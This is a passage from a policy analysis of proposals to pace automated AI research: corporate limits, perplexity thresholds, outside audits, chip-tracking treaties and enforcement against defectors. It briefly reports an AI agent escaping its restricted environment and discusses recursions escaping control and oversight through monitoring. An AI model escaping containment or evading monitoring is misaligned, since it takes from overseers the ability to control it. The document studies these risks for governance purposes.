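The leader also loses less by stopping when its rivals are close behind. If every developer has to wait at the same fixed limit, the leader loses its advantage as the others catch up. On current estimates, American companies would give up a lead of four to eight months over Chinese ones, a much smaller loss than a lead of five years. Halving everyone's pace would instead make the gap last twice as long, because a Chinese developer six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present position. Even if both countries wanted an agreement, China would probably prefer a fixed limit and the United States a slower pace.

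A common limit would make a later breakaway easier to deal with. If seven of eight developers stop and one continues, governments know whom to act against and can decide their response in advance. Their threat is also more believable because carrying it out would reduce the risk more. In the earlier illustration of six recursions with a 5% risk each, stopping one still left a 23% chance that another would escape control. Stopping the only recursion in the world would remove that danger until somebody tried again.

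### What have the companies proposed?

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains, the signatories want the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement does not call for a pause. They believe the leading companies are close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own.

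The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. OpenAI also responded as a company, saying in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

The statement has many signatories, but they differ on whether and how to pace AI development. The Decoder quotes comments they published alongside the statement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The statement would commit governments to preparing for a slowdown, but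 it does not specify who would decide to begin one.

Pachocki went further in a September essay. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

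Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
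3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time on safety research.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Of the companies' proposals, this comes closest to a rule against the activity MAIM is meant to deter.

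China would find the terms hard to accept. Amodei says the United States need not lose its lead under coordinated pacing, and the November essay combines talks with China and continued controls on chip exports. It also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The Chinese government could reasonably read this as a request to stay in second place. An agreement among American companies might still reduce the risk of losing control, but it would do little about the risk from Chinese developers unless they also slowed down.

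The most recent proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published on November 30. A commentary of the same name (Downes, 2026) quotes the proposal's two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

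Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They give the example of a pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from its restricted environment. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least after a serious incident, but it is weak evidence that one would do so for long.

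As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a violation. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive if safeguards do determine when a limit can rise. But in the 1990s the US government repeatedly raised its limits on computer exports when they began to restrict ordinary business, and AI companies would have at least as much reason to ask for higher limits.

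### Would perplexity work as the limit?

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A language model gives a probability to each word fragment that might come next. If it always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and if the probability were one in four, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

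Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures in November. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to stay within common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone.

Developers could reach a limit on pretraining loss sooner than the earlier trend suggested. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model would be more than two years away at the old rate, but about four months away at the new one.

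On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

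*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much the measure can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A limit on pre-training perplexity is particularly weak if its purpose is to prevent an automated research project. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think further training may already be enough to turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, every developer could obey the limit and still cross the automation threshold.

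They also show how a company could cheat. A model that never produced the letter "Z" would give zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity would be infinite. That is the worst possible score, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Companies might also honestly disagree about what counted as cheating.

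Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think that a shared dataset could solve the problem of comparing companies, and that developers could improve the rule over time. They worry more about what they call an overhang. While a limit prevents developers from training better models, researchers can keep discovering better ways to train them. A company that broke the rule, or waited for it to end, could then use all those discoveries at once.

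An overhang could also shorten the crossing window. Suppose eight developers wait at a fixed limit for a year while improving methods they are not yet allowed to use. If one abandons the limit and the others follow, they might all train much stronger models in the next three months. Developers that would otherwise have crossed the threshold months apart could then cross within weeks of each other, so a failed limit could cause the simultaneous crossing it was meant to prevent.

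Larsen and colleagues also want to restrict progress in training methods. That would reduce the overhang, but it would require inspectors to monitor ideas as well as training runs, and ideas are much easier to hide.

### Who would check the companies?

The first outside assessment of Anthropic's research automation shows that verification is difficult even when the company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings.

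Confidentiality is less of a problem if inspectors only have to report whether a company has stayed within a limit. But METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A rival government would have to trust the inspectors' judgment without seeing the evidence. China has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's judgment, and the United States would probably not trust a Chinese nonprofit's.

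Regular measurements could make the judgment easier. Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures. A change in that division would be an especially useful warning, since recursive self-improvement would need a lot of computing power.

Critics also object to letting the industry set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A company in the lead gains if a rule stops others from catching up. That conflict of interest is a good reason for somebody else to choose the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

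### What have governments agreed to?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on what they called "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that it creates no legally binding rules.

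The White House had also prepared a framework for examining frontier models before release. But in August it had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A secret standard might help the government catch a dangerous model, but it can't reassure rivals, because they don't know what American companies have to do.

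The clearest measure involving China is a modest one, a hotline for reporting incidents. The White House took steps in September to set it up, which Amodei welcomes. During a crisis, it could help one government explain that an escaped AI agent was an accident and not an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to a limit on AI research.

### Counting chips instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Abecassis works, has favored limits on chips and concentrated computing power. These limits would apply well before a recursion could begin, and inspectors could check them more easily than a limit on automation.

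In November 2025 the institute published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The agreement would ban training above a set amount of computing power, track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for. It would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. The research ban would help prevent the overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues, but it would intrude on science much more than a limit on finished models.

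Computing limits apply to every developer, so inspectors would not need to work out who was ahead. The limits would also cost the leading companies far more than the pacing proposals would. A developer that had invested many billions of dollars in chips would be unable to use them as planned. Countries with few chips might lose little at first, but they would give up the chance to build a large AI industry later.

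The agreement still has to deal with any member that leaves. MIRI's draft allows members to take protective action against dangerous projects, which can include sabotaging or destroying AI hardware as a last resort. Such an attack would resemble a maiming attack, but it would come after an agreed rule, inspections and warnings.

In October 2026, AI policy researcher David Manheim proposed a public commitment to punish defectors. This could let governments respond faster, because they would not have to start negotiating after a violation. It could also make clear to developers that acting quickly would not spare them punishment. But a commitment by itself doesn't help anyone detect a violation, and governments might break it if the punishment would also hurt them. If five parties defected together, the others would again have to decide whom to punish first.

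### What if several developers have already crossed?

A rule could exempt the developers that crossed the threshold early and forbid all others from crossing it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

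The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date exempted the five existing nuclear powers from its ban on nuclear weapons, so the treaty's supporters did not have to threaten them. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so nobody could rush to test a bomb in time to qualify. A future cut-off date for AI would encourage such a rush. If states agreed on a past date before anyone had automated AI research, it would exempt nobody, and the rule would apply to all developers.

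If several developers had already crossed the threshold, exempting them would leave the most dangerous projects running. A nuclear arsenal can sit unused for decades, but automated AI research keeps producing more capable systems. An AI treaty would therefore have to make these developers stop or slow down, rather than simply recognize their status. The five recognized nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons.

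The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Yet most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, so a rule can be useful without stopping everyone. Three months' notice would be far too long for AI if a recursion might finish within a year.

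### Could states manage without a trigger?

Other strategists would neither threaten a project that crossed a line nor make all developers stop at one. Mazarr proposes that states promise not to attack each other's AI projects, try to convince one another that they are not seeking domination, and prepare their societies to withstand whatever a rival's AI could do. Mazarr also expects progress to be too gradual to provide a clear line.

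This would avoid having to choose among several offenders, because crossing the threshold would not be an offense. A state could also begin much of the work alone. But reassurance is difficult if one side is secretly running a recursion, and promises not to attack do little to reassure a government that expects to lose the ability to retaliate.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 relies even less on cooperation. Under it, the United States would prepare to withstand AI-enabled weapons even if a rival were ahead. The strategy requires no inspectors and would still help if China refused to sign anything.

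Resilience is a weaker answer to loss of control, because secure networks and emergency plans could limit the damage from an escaped AI but would not stop developers from creating one. Preparations can also look aggressive, since MAIM's proponents treat fortified data centers as a warning sign.

### Do agreements need a threat behind them?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they do. Their reply applies differently to each approach, since some require much more of the other side than others.

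| Approach | Who verifies? | Who enforces? | What if one party leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not specified | Not specified | It could quickly use methods discovered during the slowdown |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside the companies | Governments, if they pass laws | Domestic law could stop a company, but not a foreign state |
| White House accord | Auditors | The companies and their boards | No legal penalty |
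| MIRI's draft | Inspectors who track chips and their use | Member states | Members could escalate to disabling its hardware |
| Mazarr's program | Each state, mostly by its own means | No common enforcer | The others rely on their resilience |
| AGI Rideout | No inspectors needed | No enforcement needed | Nothing to leave |

Within a country, ordinary law can serve as the threat. A government can fine a company, close a data center or withdraw a product, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5 in June. An American company that broke a binding speed limit would face a far more immediate threat from the US government than from Chinese sabotage.

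The United States and China have no comparable authority over them. Both can veto United Nations Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not punish either against its will. Each would have to enforce the agreement against the other. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore probably right that some threat would remain, but it need not be a threat of sabotage. Governments could restrict trade, chips or access to models, or offer rewards. China already faces restrictions on advanced chips, so a promise to relax them might influence it more than a threat to tighten them. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions in place, which would rule out that bargain.

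Enforcement would also depend on how the remaining governments treated their own companies after a breach. Suppose China left an agreement and the United States immediately released its developers from the limit. Both countries could have recursions within months, and an American threat to disrupt the Chinese ones would look like an attempt to win the race. If the United States kept its companies at the limit while it imposed penalties, China would still be the only offender. But China could move further ahead each month, so the American government would have to believe the penalties could work before its own companies fell too far behind.
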